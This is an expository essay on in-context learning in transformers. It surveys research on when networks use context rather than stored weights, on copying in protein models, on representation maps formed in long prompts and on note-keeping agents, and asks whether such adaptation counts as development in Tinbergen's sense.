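If training favours whatever lowers the loss, it should favour in-context learning only where predictions from context are more accurate than predictions from stored knowledge. Biologists make a similar prediction about plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. A water flea that detects chemicals from predators grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, while a genetically identical flea in water without predators does not. Plasticity tends to evolve when the environment varies and reliable cues indicate its current state. In a stable environment, a fixed trait does as well and avoids the disadvantages of plasticity.

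Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested whether the same two conditions determine how transformers learn. They compared in-context learning to plasticity and in-weight learning to genetic evolution. They varied the training tasks in cue reliability, which is how well a single prompt specifies the right task, and environmental stability, which is how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next.

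In their first task, the network had to continue a wave, A sin(x + φ). Each prompt gave ten points on the wave and then a new x. The experimenters made the cues less reliable by adding noise with variance σ² to the points. They controlled stability through the wave's height A and its shift φ, which changed at each training step t according to

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ.

θ stands for A and φ together, and θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw. The wave is new at every step when α = 0 and never changes when α = 1.

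The second task used the 1,623 handwritten characters of Omniglot. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled characters and then a new image of one of them, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. The label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ. At each training step, every character kept its hidden label with probability γ, and the experimenters again expressed stability as α = 2γ − 1.

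To see which source a network relied on, they gave it prompts based on a task unrelated to the current training task. They then measured the error of its answer against the answer implied by the prompt, E_ICL, and against the answer implied by training, E_IWL. The preference score is

S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL).

Suppose the prompt implies 0.8, the current training wave implies −0.4, and the network outputs 0.6. The squared errors are 0.04 and 1, so S is about 0.96, meaning the network follows the context much more closely than the training wave. An output of 0.2, halfway between the two implied values, gives an S of 0.5. S measures which source the network follows, not how well it performs the task, and a network that has learned nothing may also score near 0.5.

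Ku and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps under 273 configurations, with three random starts each, for 819 runs in all. They tried 132 combinations of stability and reliability for each task, and nine sizes of the character set.

The results largely followed the biological prediction. In both tasks, networks relied on their weights when the environment was very stable and on the context when it was volatile and the cues were reliable. In the character task, cue reliability mattered most until α reached about 0.95, after which the preference for context fell steeply. According to one heading in the paper, stable environments favour in-context learning, but the text under it and the accompanying figure show that they favour in-weight learning.

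The evidence from the waves is harder to interpret, because the updating rule changes the variety of the tasks as well as their stability. Averaging each wave with the last one keeps A and φ near the middle of their ranges. In the long run, their variance is only (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the variance of fresh draws, or one ninth at α = 0.8. A network could then do fairly well by storing a single average wave. The character task avoids this problem, since each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every level of stability, except when the set is completely fixed.

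The biological prediction failed in one case. When the labels in the prompt were always correct, networks kept using the context even if the characters' labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context may have almost no disadvantage for a transformer once it has learned how, or that storing the labels may be too hard to learn. The small model by Singh and colleagues fits both suggestions. In that model, in-context learning gave way to another strategy only if it left some loss for that strategy to remove, and copying a perfectly reliable label leaves no loss.

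### Which strategy comes first

The environment also did not determine the order in which the strategies appeared. In a stable environment, networks trained on characters first used the context and later shifted to their weights. Networks trained on waves in an environment of medium stability did the reverse.

Ku and colleagues explain the order in which the strategies appear by how hard each one is to learn. Copying a label from the prompt requires only a simple matching circuit, whereas storing labels requires learning 1,623 separate facts. With waves, storing one curve is easy, but inferring a new curve from ten points requires a regression algorithm inside the forward pass. To measure the difficulty, they trained networks in environments where only one strategy could work and added up the loss over all of training, so a strategy that a network learns quickly has a low total. Using the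 context had the lower total for characters and the higher total for waves. In both tasks, the strategy that had appeared first had the lower total.

They then directly varied how much training it takes to memorize the labels by changing the number of characters. Sampling all N characters at least once takes roughly N ln N random draws, or about 12,000 for 1,623 characters and 460 for 100. With α = 0.999 and prompt labels that were 95% reliable, networks trained on all 1,623 characters relied mainly on the context throughout. Networks trained on 100 relied mainly on stored labels at first (a preference score below 0.2) and later switched to the context.

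This is good causal evidence about the starting point, because only the number of characters changed. It explains the later switch less well, since a small set of labels should remain easy to store. However, the environment was not quite fixed. At α = 0.999, a label changes about once every 2,000 steps, or 25 times in a run, while the training schedule steadily shrinks the weight updates. Late in training, the weights may have failed to keep up. The experimenters did not test this.

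Ku and colleagues compare the shift from context to weights with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger later develops without one. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, and some grew wings without the usual cross-vein. He bred from those flies, and eventually some of their descendants lacked the vein even without the heat.

The comparison fits what happens to the cue better than the process. Waddington changed a population by choosing which flies could breed, whereas Ku and colleagues updated one network at a time. The networks that Singh and colleagues studied also still depended partly on the cue, since they almost never gave the right label unless it appeared somewhere in the context. Ku and colleagues claim only a functional analogy, in that both systems adapt to how predictable their environment is over different timescales,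 and not that weights work like genes.

### In-context learning as inference

An older account explains in-context learning as a way of working out what kind of document the model is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from much the same point as Riechers and colleagues, that the beginning of a document carries information about the rest. A biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call such a pattern a concept, and describe the best prediction as an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the text so far:

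p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

A prompt that lists names and nationalities differs from real biographies, which do not jump from "German" to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples can still identify the concept if each one carries more information about it than the jumps take away. Suppose two concepts start out equally likely. If each example is four times as probable under the right concept, but the jump after it halves the odds in that concept's favour, the odds double with each example and reach 32 to 1 after five.

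They tested the account on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, both learned to use examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when every training document came from the same concept. Training on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens did not produce in-context learning either. The networks also failed on concepts absent from training, so the experiment supports an account in which they recognise tasks rather than learn new ones.

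On this account, the selected effect of in-context learning is to help predict the rest of a document. But networks that predict documents about equally well can differ in how well they learn from a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and the LSTM had a loss of 1.35. On prompts with 64 examples, the transformer's accuracy was 81% and the LSTM's was 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better because its design resembled the process that had generated the documents.

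### Loss against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft and colleagues try to explain which strategy a network will use at each point in training. They use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem given limited resources. They study the two strategies that Raventós and colleagues compared, generalised to other tasks. The memorising predictor is limited to the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor covers the whole range those tasks came from.

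Memorising nearly always gives a lower training loss, but it needs a longer description because it has to list the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks favour simple solutions and that evidence accumulates more slowly as training goes on. After an amount of training N, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1−a) ΔL − C,

where ΔL is the advantage of memorising in loss and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constant γ scales the evidence, and a controls how fast its accumulation slows. The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two strategies, with a share of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) for memorising.

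Early in training, C outweighs the other term and the network generalises. It crosses over to memorising when η = 0. With γ = 1, a = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 20, this happens at N = 40,000. If C doubles, the crossover comes four times as late, at N = 160,000. More tasks mean a longer list and usually a smaller advantage for memorising, so the time to the crossover should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the experiments, although the last points of the series drifted from the prediction.

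They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor. For each setting, they fitted only three parameters: γ, a and an exponent in the complexity penalty. The formula matched networks trained on regression, on classification and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn, including some left out of the fitting. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation in their outputs on average. This is impressive for so few parameters, although two strategies cover nearly all of the behaviour in these settings. The results also come from sequences of familiar tasks, and the link between compressed code and what is simple for a transformer is an assumption.

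Ku and colleagues object that this approach focuses on the best final strategy and does not easily explain the transitions. That seems unfair, since the formula predicts when a transition will happen. In both accounts, a network adopts the less complex strategy first. They differ mainly in how they measure complexity. One uses compressed code, which describes a strategy without reference to any network, and the other uses the total loss during training, which depends on how easily a transformer learns the strategy.

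### What an optimum explains

What in-context learning does best doesn't settle what it is for, because "optimal for the training data" can mean two things. The memorising predictor is optimal for the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor is optimal for the wider range of tasks, most of which the network never sees. Raventós and colleagues therefore called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian, but Wurgaft and colleagues call it approximately Bayesian when they count the preference for simplicity as part of the problem.

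If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a network with a limited set of training tasks generalises because generalising is simple and lowers the loss on those tasks. Its success on new tasks does not explain why it generalises, because no new task ever affected the weights. That success is a current utility rather than a selected effect, and is accidental as far as training is concerned. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, met new regression problems at every training step, so success on new problems did shape their weights.

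Showing that a trait is optimal also does not explain how it arose. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the best strategy was the same for transformers and recurrent networks, but only the transformers learned in context. An optimum explains why a network has a strategy only if the network can learn that strategy and some process moves it towards the optimum. Wurgaft and colleagues provide part of this explanation by assuming that loss and simplicity guide training, but their formula does not describe the weight changes that produce either strategy.

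### Old effects and new uses

Protein models show how a current use can conflict with what training favoured. These models learn to fill in hidden positions in a protein's chain of amino acids. Biologists use the resulting probabilities to judge whether a protein is likely to work, because higher probabilities tend to go with better laboratory results.

Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, noticed that many of the proteins with the best scores contained repeats. When they attached a second copy to each of 1,000 natural protein segments, the transformer ESM2 became almost completely certain of every amino acid. It became just as certain about doubled random sequences, although doubling a random sequence does not make it a working protein.

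To confirm that the model was copying, the researchers hid one position and changed the matching position in the other copy. In one segment, the model had correctly predicted tryptophan, a large, water-repelling amino acid. When they put lysine, a charged amino acid, in the matching position, the model predicted lysine instead. Across thousands of segments, its predictions shifted in the same way towards whatever the other copy contained, which showed that information in the context overrode what the model had learned about proteins.

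Kantroo and colleagues measured the models' scores, not the fitness of the altered proteins, but the doubled random sequences leave little doubt that the scores can mislead. They are less certain why the models copy. Copying might have helped the models predict repeats in the training data, or it might be a side effect of the transformer design. A protein model with a different design, BiMamba-S, became only gradually more certain as repeats accumulated, which suggests that design matters. But the larger of two RNA models used a reversed and complemented copy, a pattern common in real RNA, as readily as an exact repeat. It did not use copies that were only reversed or only complemented, which are not biologically meaningful. This points to the training data, at least for that pattern.

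If copying was reinforced in training because the data contained repeats, then its selected effect is to lower the training loss, and this effect now works against the people who use the scores. Buller discusses a similar case in biology, the segregation distorter, a fruit fly gene that spreads by disrupting the formation of sex cells, even though males with two copies are sterile or die early. Biologists do not usually call this disruption the gene's function, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a function must also benefit the larger system that contains the trait. Copying meets this condition if the larger system is the network in training, but not if the system also includes the laboratory that uses the network.

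The opposite case is a trait whose current use does not explain its origin. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named this exaptation. Their best-known example is feathers, which may have evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly. The copying in protein models is not an exaptation when it spoils the scores, because an exaptation must be useful now.

In many uses of language models, in-context learning may serve a purpose other than the one it arose for. Suppose a company invents five categories for customer complaints, puts some labelled complaints in a prompt and has a model sort the rest. No training document used those categories. If the model can do this because training favoured keeping track of patterns in documents, then sorting complaints is a current utility of an ability that arose for another reason.

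It is hard to say how different the new use is. Training text contains glossaries, quizzes and tables, in which a few entries show how to complete the next one, so training may have rewarded something close to using examples to sort complaints. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without such passages. If it still learned from lists of examples, the case for exaptation would be stronger.

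A new use can also become a selected effect. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which manufacturers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the makers began to sell it as a toy and improve it for that purpose. Developers do something similar when they find that customers rely on examples in prompts and then fine-tune a model to follow them more accurately. Using examples in a prompt to sort complaints could therefore be an exaptation in a base model, but it is also a selected effect in the version fine-tuned for such tasks.

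## Is adaptation in context a new level of development?

Tinbergen wrote in 1963 that the causation of adult behaviour, or mechanism, "grades into" ontogeny, and that the difference is partly one of time scale. Fifty years later, in a review of the four questions, the biologists Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland added that anyone who describes a mechanism has to specify when in development it operates. A young sparrow's rambling song and its finished song the next spring come from different mechanisms, and development leads from one to the other.

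A transformer also passes through a series of states as it reads a prompt. Let sₜ be the store of keys and values after t tokens, xₜ the latest token and w the weights. Then

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ; w) and yₜ = G(sₜ₋₁, xₜ; w),

where F updates the store and G produces the output yₜ. To explain a single answer, we can take sₜ₋₁ as given, and this is a mechanism at a specified moment. We can also ask how the store came to contain what it does, which is a question about the history of this instance. The pairing of veltch with blue, for example, is both part of the present state and the result of an earlier event.

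Development requires more than a history of this sort. A pocket calculator with a memory key fits the same two equations, but nobody thinks it develops when someone stores a 7 in it. One could hold that adaptation in context meets the further requirement fully, partly, or not at all.

### Input or life history

Adaptation in context is arguably part of the mechanism, because a conversation doesn't change the weights and the state it builds up disappears afterwards. The stored keys and values only save the software from recomputing them, so the model's answer is still a fixed function of the weights and the text so far, and the instance's apparent history is just a long input.

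But a state isn't a mere input just because it can be recomputed from a record. Given the same starting weights, data and random choices, engineers could in principle recompute a model's trained weights too, and nobody concludes that training is part of the mechanism. A better argument for treating the state as an input is that the earlier text remains available. When the model answers "blue", its attention heads draw on vectors computed from the original example, whereas a sparrow in spring has only a brain changed by the song it heard the summer before. This argument depends on the architecture, however, because Mamba keeps only a summary of earlier text in its present state.

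The opposite view is that adaptation in context is development. *Tinbergen's fourth question, ontogeny* (2010), a book chapter, describes ontogeny as the development of behaviour within the individual. If the individual is an instance, the first messages in its conversation can change how it handles everything that follows. For example, if a user says that "Mercury" means a software project, the model reads the word that way for the rest of the conversation. This change can still count as development even though it ends with the conversation, because a sparrow's song also ends when the sparrow dies.

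### Learning at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the view that adaptation in context differs only in degree from pre-training, the long initial training on text. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A component's update frequency is the number of times it changes per unit of time, where one unit is a single update step on one data point. On this account, pre-training is a form of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set.

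Part of this rests on an exact result about linear attention. Instead of keeping every key and value separately, a layer of this kind can keep a single table M and add each new pair to it:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The table's output for a query q is Mₜq. The loss −vₜ·(Mkₜ) falls as the table's output for the key kₜ moves in the direction of vₜ. The derivative of this loss with respect to M is −vₜkₜᵀ, so a step of gradient descent with step size 1 adds exactly vₜkₜᵀ to the table. Ordinary training also adds a product of two vectors to a layer's weights W, replacing W with W − ηδxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ measures the error at its output.

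The resemblance is limited because in training δ depends on what the weights currently produce, while in this simple layer the amount added depends only on the input. Suppose the key (1, 0) comes with the value 3 and the key (0, 1) with the value 5. The table becomes (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. If the first pair appears again, the table becomes (6, 5) and the same query returns 6. Training on the squared error would have left the 3 unchanged, because the error was already zero. The order of the pairs also doesn't affect the table, because the table is a sum. Behrouz and colleagues also discuss memories that use the delta rule, which subtracts what the table already returns, and these are closer to ordinary training.

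The larger claim, that pre-training is in-context learning, is mostly a redescription. It depends on defining in-context learning broadly, as any adaptation to a context. Under the usual definition, which requires fixed weights, the claim is false, and no experiment could decide between the two definitions.

Ordinary transformers also occupy only the two ends of the proposed scale. Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite update frequency, because it computes a new solution from the whole context for each token, and the feed-forward weights a frequency of zero. To fill the gap, they designed a model called Hope, in which successive blocks of weights update at different intervals, so one block might change every 16 tokens and another every 1,024. They report promising results for Hope on continual learning and long contexts. Success there would show that intermediate speeds are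 useful, but not that a prompt and a training run already do the same thing to an existing language model.

Their own comparison with amnesia emphasises the gap. They liken current language models to a person who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones, because nothing in the context ever reaches the feed-forward weights. They attribute the division between training and use to this missing transfer, not to speed. Transfer is a more useful idea for Tinbergen's scheme than update frequency because it concerns what a change affects afterwards.

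### Five tests for development

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn over time, uses persistence to distinguish learning after deployment from extra computation. A model that samples several answers and picks the best may do better on one question, but it is usually unchanged afterwards. Persistence is a sensible requirement for learning, although the calculator's memory also meets it.

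The following five tests are this reference's own synthesis, and neither biologists nor machine learning researchers use them as a standard set.

1. Persistence: does the change outlast the input that caused it?
2. Accumulation: do further experiences build on earlier ones?
3. Order: would the same experiences in a different order have a different result?
4. New organisation: does the system acquire a structure it did not have, or only fill a place in an existing one?
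5. Effect on later learning: does the change alter what the system learns from new input?

Song learning in the white-crowned sparrow passes all five tests. The song lasts into the next spring and improves with practice, the bird's brain changes, and a song heard early has more effect than the same song heard later. Once its own song has settled, the bird learns new ones much less readily. The calculator passes the persistence test and, if it can add to the stored number, a weak version of the accumulation test.

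Two cases in the table below need explanation. In test-time training, software updates some of a model's weights while the model processes the input it is responding to. In context distillation, developers train a model to give the answers it previously gave with a prompt, but without that prompt.

| Case | Persistence | Accumulation | Order | New organisation | Effect on later learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
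| A single lookup | Until the context ends | No | Hardly any | No | None expected |
| A few-shot prompt | Until the context ends | Yes | Yes | Little | Slight |
| A very long prompt | Until the context ends | Yes, with exceptions | Not directly tested | Yes, in the activations | Weak in tests so far |
| An agent that keeps notes | As long as the files last | Yes | Probably | In the notes, not in the network | Probably strong |
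| Test-time training | Usually until the context ends | Yes | Depends on the update rule | Possible | Yes, within the context |
| Context distilled into weights | In every later instance | Yes, but with a risk of forgetting | Yes, over several rounds | Possible | Likely |

The upper rows follow from what is known about mechanism. Looking up veltch uses one stored pair and does not change how the model treats quamo. A few-shot prompt does more, because the order of its examples matters and earlier examples influence later ones, but it adds little new organisation if it mainly triggers knowledge already in the weights. The long prompt and the note-keeping agent are harder to judge, and researchers have recently run experiments on both.

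### A new map in the activations

In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long context can reorganise a model's representations. They placed common, unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between neighbouring words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of words, but not the grid.

For each word, the experimenters averaged the activations over its appearances in the last 50 tokens, then projected the averages onto the two directions of greatest variation. With a short context, the words showed no sign of the grid, but with a long one they formed a somewhat uneven version of it. A ring of words gave a similar result. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their usual meanings would suggest, but in a late layer they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the experimenters had put them.

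To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. It is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. Take three words in a line, and suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number. If the words have the values 0, 4 and 1, the energy is 16 + 9 = 25, counting each pair once. If they have the values 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2. Giving all three words the same value would bring the energy to zero without representing anything, so it helps to divide by the total over all pairs. The result is then 25/26, or about 0.96, for the first arrangement and 2/6, or about 0.33, for the second.

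The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. On larger grids, the model needed more context before it improved. Park and colleagues take the timing as evidence that the model first works out the structure and then uses it. In a preliminary experiment, they also found that altering the activations along the main directions of the map affected the model's accuracy.

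The model's existing organisation limited the new one it formed in context. When the experimenters put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the normal weekly cycle still dominated the activations. The scrambled ring appeared only in weaker directions, although with enough context the model's answers followed it. This resembles development in that a new structure forms on top of an old one, but adults can also learn temporary maps. Park and colleagues compare their results with brain imaging of people who saw similar sequences of pictures, and few biologists would call learning one such map a stage of a person's development.

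Whether the model uses the map is disputed. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, in which induction heads choose the next word by copying one that followed the current word earlier. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one, so copying it always gives a valid step. In the paper's experiments, disabling the relevant heads made performance substantially worse.

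Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has already appeared after l steps is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. For 25 words and 50 steps, this is about 87%, so a perfect copier should already do well. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. But this rules out only a perfect copier, and induction heads may need several repetitions before they work reliably.

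*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gives some support to Park and colleagues. In a similar grid task with contexts of 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model increasingly favoured neighbours over other words as the context grew. A condition designed to separate copying from use of the graph's structure suggested that copying did not fully explain this. The two accounts are compatible if the model's predictions depend mostly on induction heads and partly on the map.

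### A map that does little later

The fifth test requires the map to affect what the model learns next. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) examined this in four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one OLMo 2 model. They reproduced Park and colleagues' main result, but in some combinations of model and graph the map formed early and then deteriorated as the context grew.

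One experiment compared two ways of presenting the same walk. When the walk was the beginning of the model's own answer, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, and the models often failed. The map was just as good in both cases. We would expect this result if the models relied mostly on induction heads to continue the walk, because when the walk is in the user's message, the current token is no longer the walk's last word.

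Another experiment tested later learning more directly. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and then had to apply the rule to a new word. The words were in random positions, so the model needed the map to work out what the examples had in common. On a grid of 16 words, the models reached about 40% accuracy, and they did worse on most other tasks. For rules that moved one step, guessing a neighbour already seen in the walk would have scored about 33% on that grid.

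The models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, and some then exceeded 75%. They could therefore learn the rule, but made little use of a map they had inferred themselves. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than during the walk.

Lepori and colleagues then gave longer walks to four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better, possibly because writing out the steps turns an implicit structure into text that the model can read. In the models tested, a long context produced new organisation but had little effect on later learning.

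### Thirteen agents on an island

An agent that keeps notes records what it finds in the form that Lepori and colleagues' models used best. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied such agents on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but gave them no task.

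Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and restored the island, but kept the agent's files. These contained a record of events, a collection of facts and techniques, and any programs the agent had written. The weights never changed, so anything an agent carried from one hour to the next had to be in its files.

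The agents diverged. Eight climbed to the highest point on the island. Agent 12 never climbed onto a raised platform, and in 25 successive sessions it arranged blocks into figures, including a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it would read its list of finished figures and choose one that was not on it. The first differences presumably came from the random choice of tokens, and the notes then preserved them. The experiment had no group of agents whose files the software also cleared every hour, so it could not show how much of the divergence depended on the notes.

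To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had empty notes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, but only two of the 13 inexperienced agents did. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the others, and more of them threw a block up there from below. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

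The experimenters then edited the notes of three agents and ran each edited version five times on every task. Agent 2 had found that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When they removed every mention of this technique, it built two towers, the most the original twelve cubes allow, instead of six. Its other scores did not change. Agent 1 had recorded that a block thrown in mid-jump goes higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point, though it placed more objects there by carrying them. These are small samples from selected agents, but the edits show that particular notes caused these differences in behaviour.

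Notes could also hold an agent back. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers when the experimenters removed this belief. Inexperienced agents had learned to stack blocks well enough within the hour, so the old note seems to have limited what Agent 7 learned from new experience. Such errors are not always permanent, since another agent that had recorded that the rock could not be placed later tried again at a greater height and succeeded.

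Cloos and colleagues compare this period of play with childhood, because it comes before anyone gives the agent work to do. The comparison fits in that the agent accumulates knowledge that affects its later behaviour. It fits growth less well, because a child's brain changes along with the child's knowledge, while the network that reads the notes in the thirtieth hour is identical to the one that wrote them in the first.

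The agent wrote its own notes, used them to decide what to try next, and added the results. Agent 12's notes never included the technique for reaching platforms, and the agent continued to avoid platforms when the experimenters tested it. One might object that the agent has only read a manual, as a cook can follow a recipe without having learned the dish, but a manual written by someone else does not usually depend on what its reader has done.

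### When the weights change

Whether a model's weights change is a poor guide to whether its learning lasts. In the forms of test-time training that Behrouz and colleagues discuss, the software alters some weights for one input and then restores their starting values, so the model loses what it learned from that context. The island agents keep knowledge for 30 hours with no change of weights. Defining development as a change of weights would therefore include test-time training but exclude the island agents, whose learning lasts longer.

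Versions of test-time training can also differ on the other tests. An update rule that corrects errors starts from the result of the previous update, so order matters and earlier learning affects what comes next. A rule that only adds up products, like the simple table of linear attention, gives the same result in any order. If an engineer kept the changed weights instead of discarding them, the same procedure would pass the test of persistence.

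Context distillation makes the change last by design. Write C for the context, x for a question and y for a possible answer. Developers look for new weights w′ that reduce the average, over many questions, of

Σ p(y | C, x; w) ln [p(y | C, x; w) / p(y | x; w′)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This is zero when the new model answers without the context exactly as the old one did with it. Suppose that with the veltch examples a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1, but without them it gives each 0.5. The penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training reduces it by moving the second pair of probabilities towards the first. The result has to serve many questions at once, unlike the exact weight change that reproduces a context's effect on one query.

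Before distillation, we explain the answer "blue" by pointing to examples in the context. After distillation, the model gives that answer in every new conversation, and we explain it by pointing to an event in training. Hou and colleagues allow for this in their survey by letting a method's classification change when the place where an ability is stored changes.

Repeated distillation can disrupt what a model learned in earlier rounds. Hou and colleagues recount that training a language model on a series of new tasks can damage its earlier abilities, including instruction following and safety behaviour, although some of the apparent loss is recoverable. What a model knows after several rounds may therefore depend on the order of those rounds. Notes do less damage of this kind because a new entry leaves the old ones in place, and the island agents rarely deleted anything.

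### Which individual?

The five tests describe a change, but whose development it would be depends on whether we treat the weights or the instance as the individual.

| Case | The weights as the individual | The instance as the individual |
|---|---|---|
| A single lookup | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| A few-shot prompt | Mechanism | Mostly mechanism |
| A very long prompt | Mechanism | Borderline |
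| An agent that keeps notes | Mechanism | Development |
| Test-time training | Development only if the changes remain | Borderline or development, depending on the method |
| Context distilled into weights | Development | Ancestral history for instances that start afterwards |

If the individual is the weights, the 13 island agents were one individual in 13 situations. That individual did not change during the 30 hours, and the notes were only input. This view reasonably explains what the agents had in common. Almost all discovered that the rock can create cubes, and their shared weights, instructions and surroundings explain why.

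The weights cannot explain why Agent 12 stayed on the ground while others climbed, because all 13 agents had the same weights, starting instructions and island. We need the history of that particular instance, including what it tried and recorded, just as we need a particular sparrow's early experience to explain its dialect. When we explain differences between the agents, the instance is the individual, and its history is an ontogeny.

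The same reasoning doesn't make every prompt a case of development. An instance that looks up the colour of veltch also has a history that other instances lack, but retrieving one fact fails most of the tests. A long prompt has a better claim to count as development because it can produce new organisation. If newer models turn out to use such maps when they learn further tasks, that would strengthen the claim, even if the maps lasted no longer than they do now.

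Treating the instance as an individual creates a problem, because instances do not stay separate as animals do. Cloos and colleagues could copy an agent's files, remove a belief from the copy, and run the original and edited versions side by side. The five runs of the unedited version all had the same past, so each could equally be called Agent 2. Someone could also give the files to a different model, which would keep the recorded experience but replace the network that processes it. We can normally trace an animal's past by following its body, but for an instance we have to specify which weights, context and files we are following before we can ask how it developed.

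## Do the four questions still have separate answers?

Tinbergen's scheme relies on the claim that an answer to one of the four questions does not also answer another. In their review of the scheme, Bateson and Laland cite the ethologist Jerry Hogan, who made this point in 1994. The answers can still inform one another.

A dispute about human height illustrates the difference. In 2020 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argued that men grow taller than women because their bodies take longer to produce enough oestrogen to stop bone growth. She concluded that sexual selection, such as competition between males that favours larger ones, seems unnecessary as an explanation. Bergman and Beehner, in *Leveling with Tinbergen*, object that hormones explain how the height difference comes about but leave open whether larger men once had more offspring. *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*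 (2024) calls it a common error to substitute a mechanistic explanation for an evolutionary one, or the reverse.

Evidence about one question can still help with another. Among primates, females are larger in some species, while males are more than three times the size of females in others, and these differences vary with the species' mating systems. Bergman and Beehner would expect little variation if the difference in height between the sexes were mostly a by-product of how hormones work, much as all primates have four limbs. Comparing species across the family tree therefore supports an explanation by selection, although the family tree is not itself that explanation.

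### Testing the pairs

Suppose two networks compute in the same way but have different histories. The same description of how they compute fits both, so it can't also explain how each came to compute that way. We can test whether any two of the four questions have separate answers by looking for systems that share an answer to one and differ on the other.

Failing to find such a case proves less, because one answer can determine another without being the same answer. Repeating a training run exactly gives essentially the same network, so a complete account of the network's ontogeny determines its mechanism. But the record of that run, which may be trillions of tokens long, does not explain how the network finds the colour of veltch.

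| Pair | First answer the same, second different | Second answer the same, first different |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and ontogeny | A hand-built and a trained regression layer | Classifiers trained alike except for random choices (indirect evidence) |
| Mechanism and function | Copying in a protein model, which helps in training and misleads biologists | Regression in context by transformers and by Mamba |
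| Mechanism and phylogeny | No clean case | Counting and recognition circuits in one transformer design |
| Ontogeny and function | Current utility only | Networks that reach the same strategy by different routes |
| Ontogeny and phylogeny | Transformers and recurrent networks trained on the same data | One design trained on different data |
| Function and phylogeny | In-context learning in separately designed architectures | No controlled comparison |

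The questions of mechanism and ontogeny can still have separate answers. The hand-built regression layer of von Oswald and colleagues was never trained, yet it computes the same sum as the trained one. Similar training can also produce different results. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra (2023) describes research in which she and her co-authors repeatedly trained the same kind of text classifier with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The finished networks fell into distinct clusters, and a network's cluster predicted how it would generalise.

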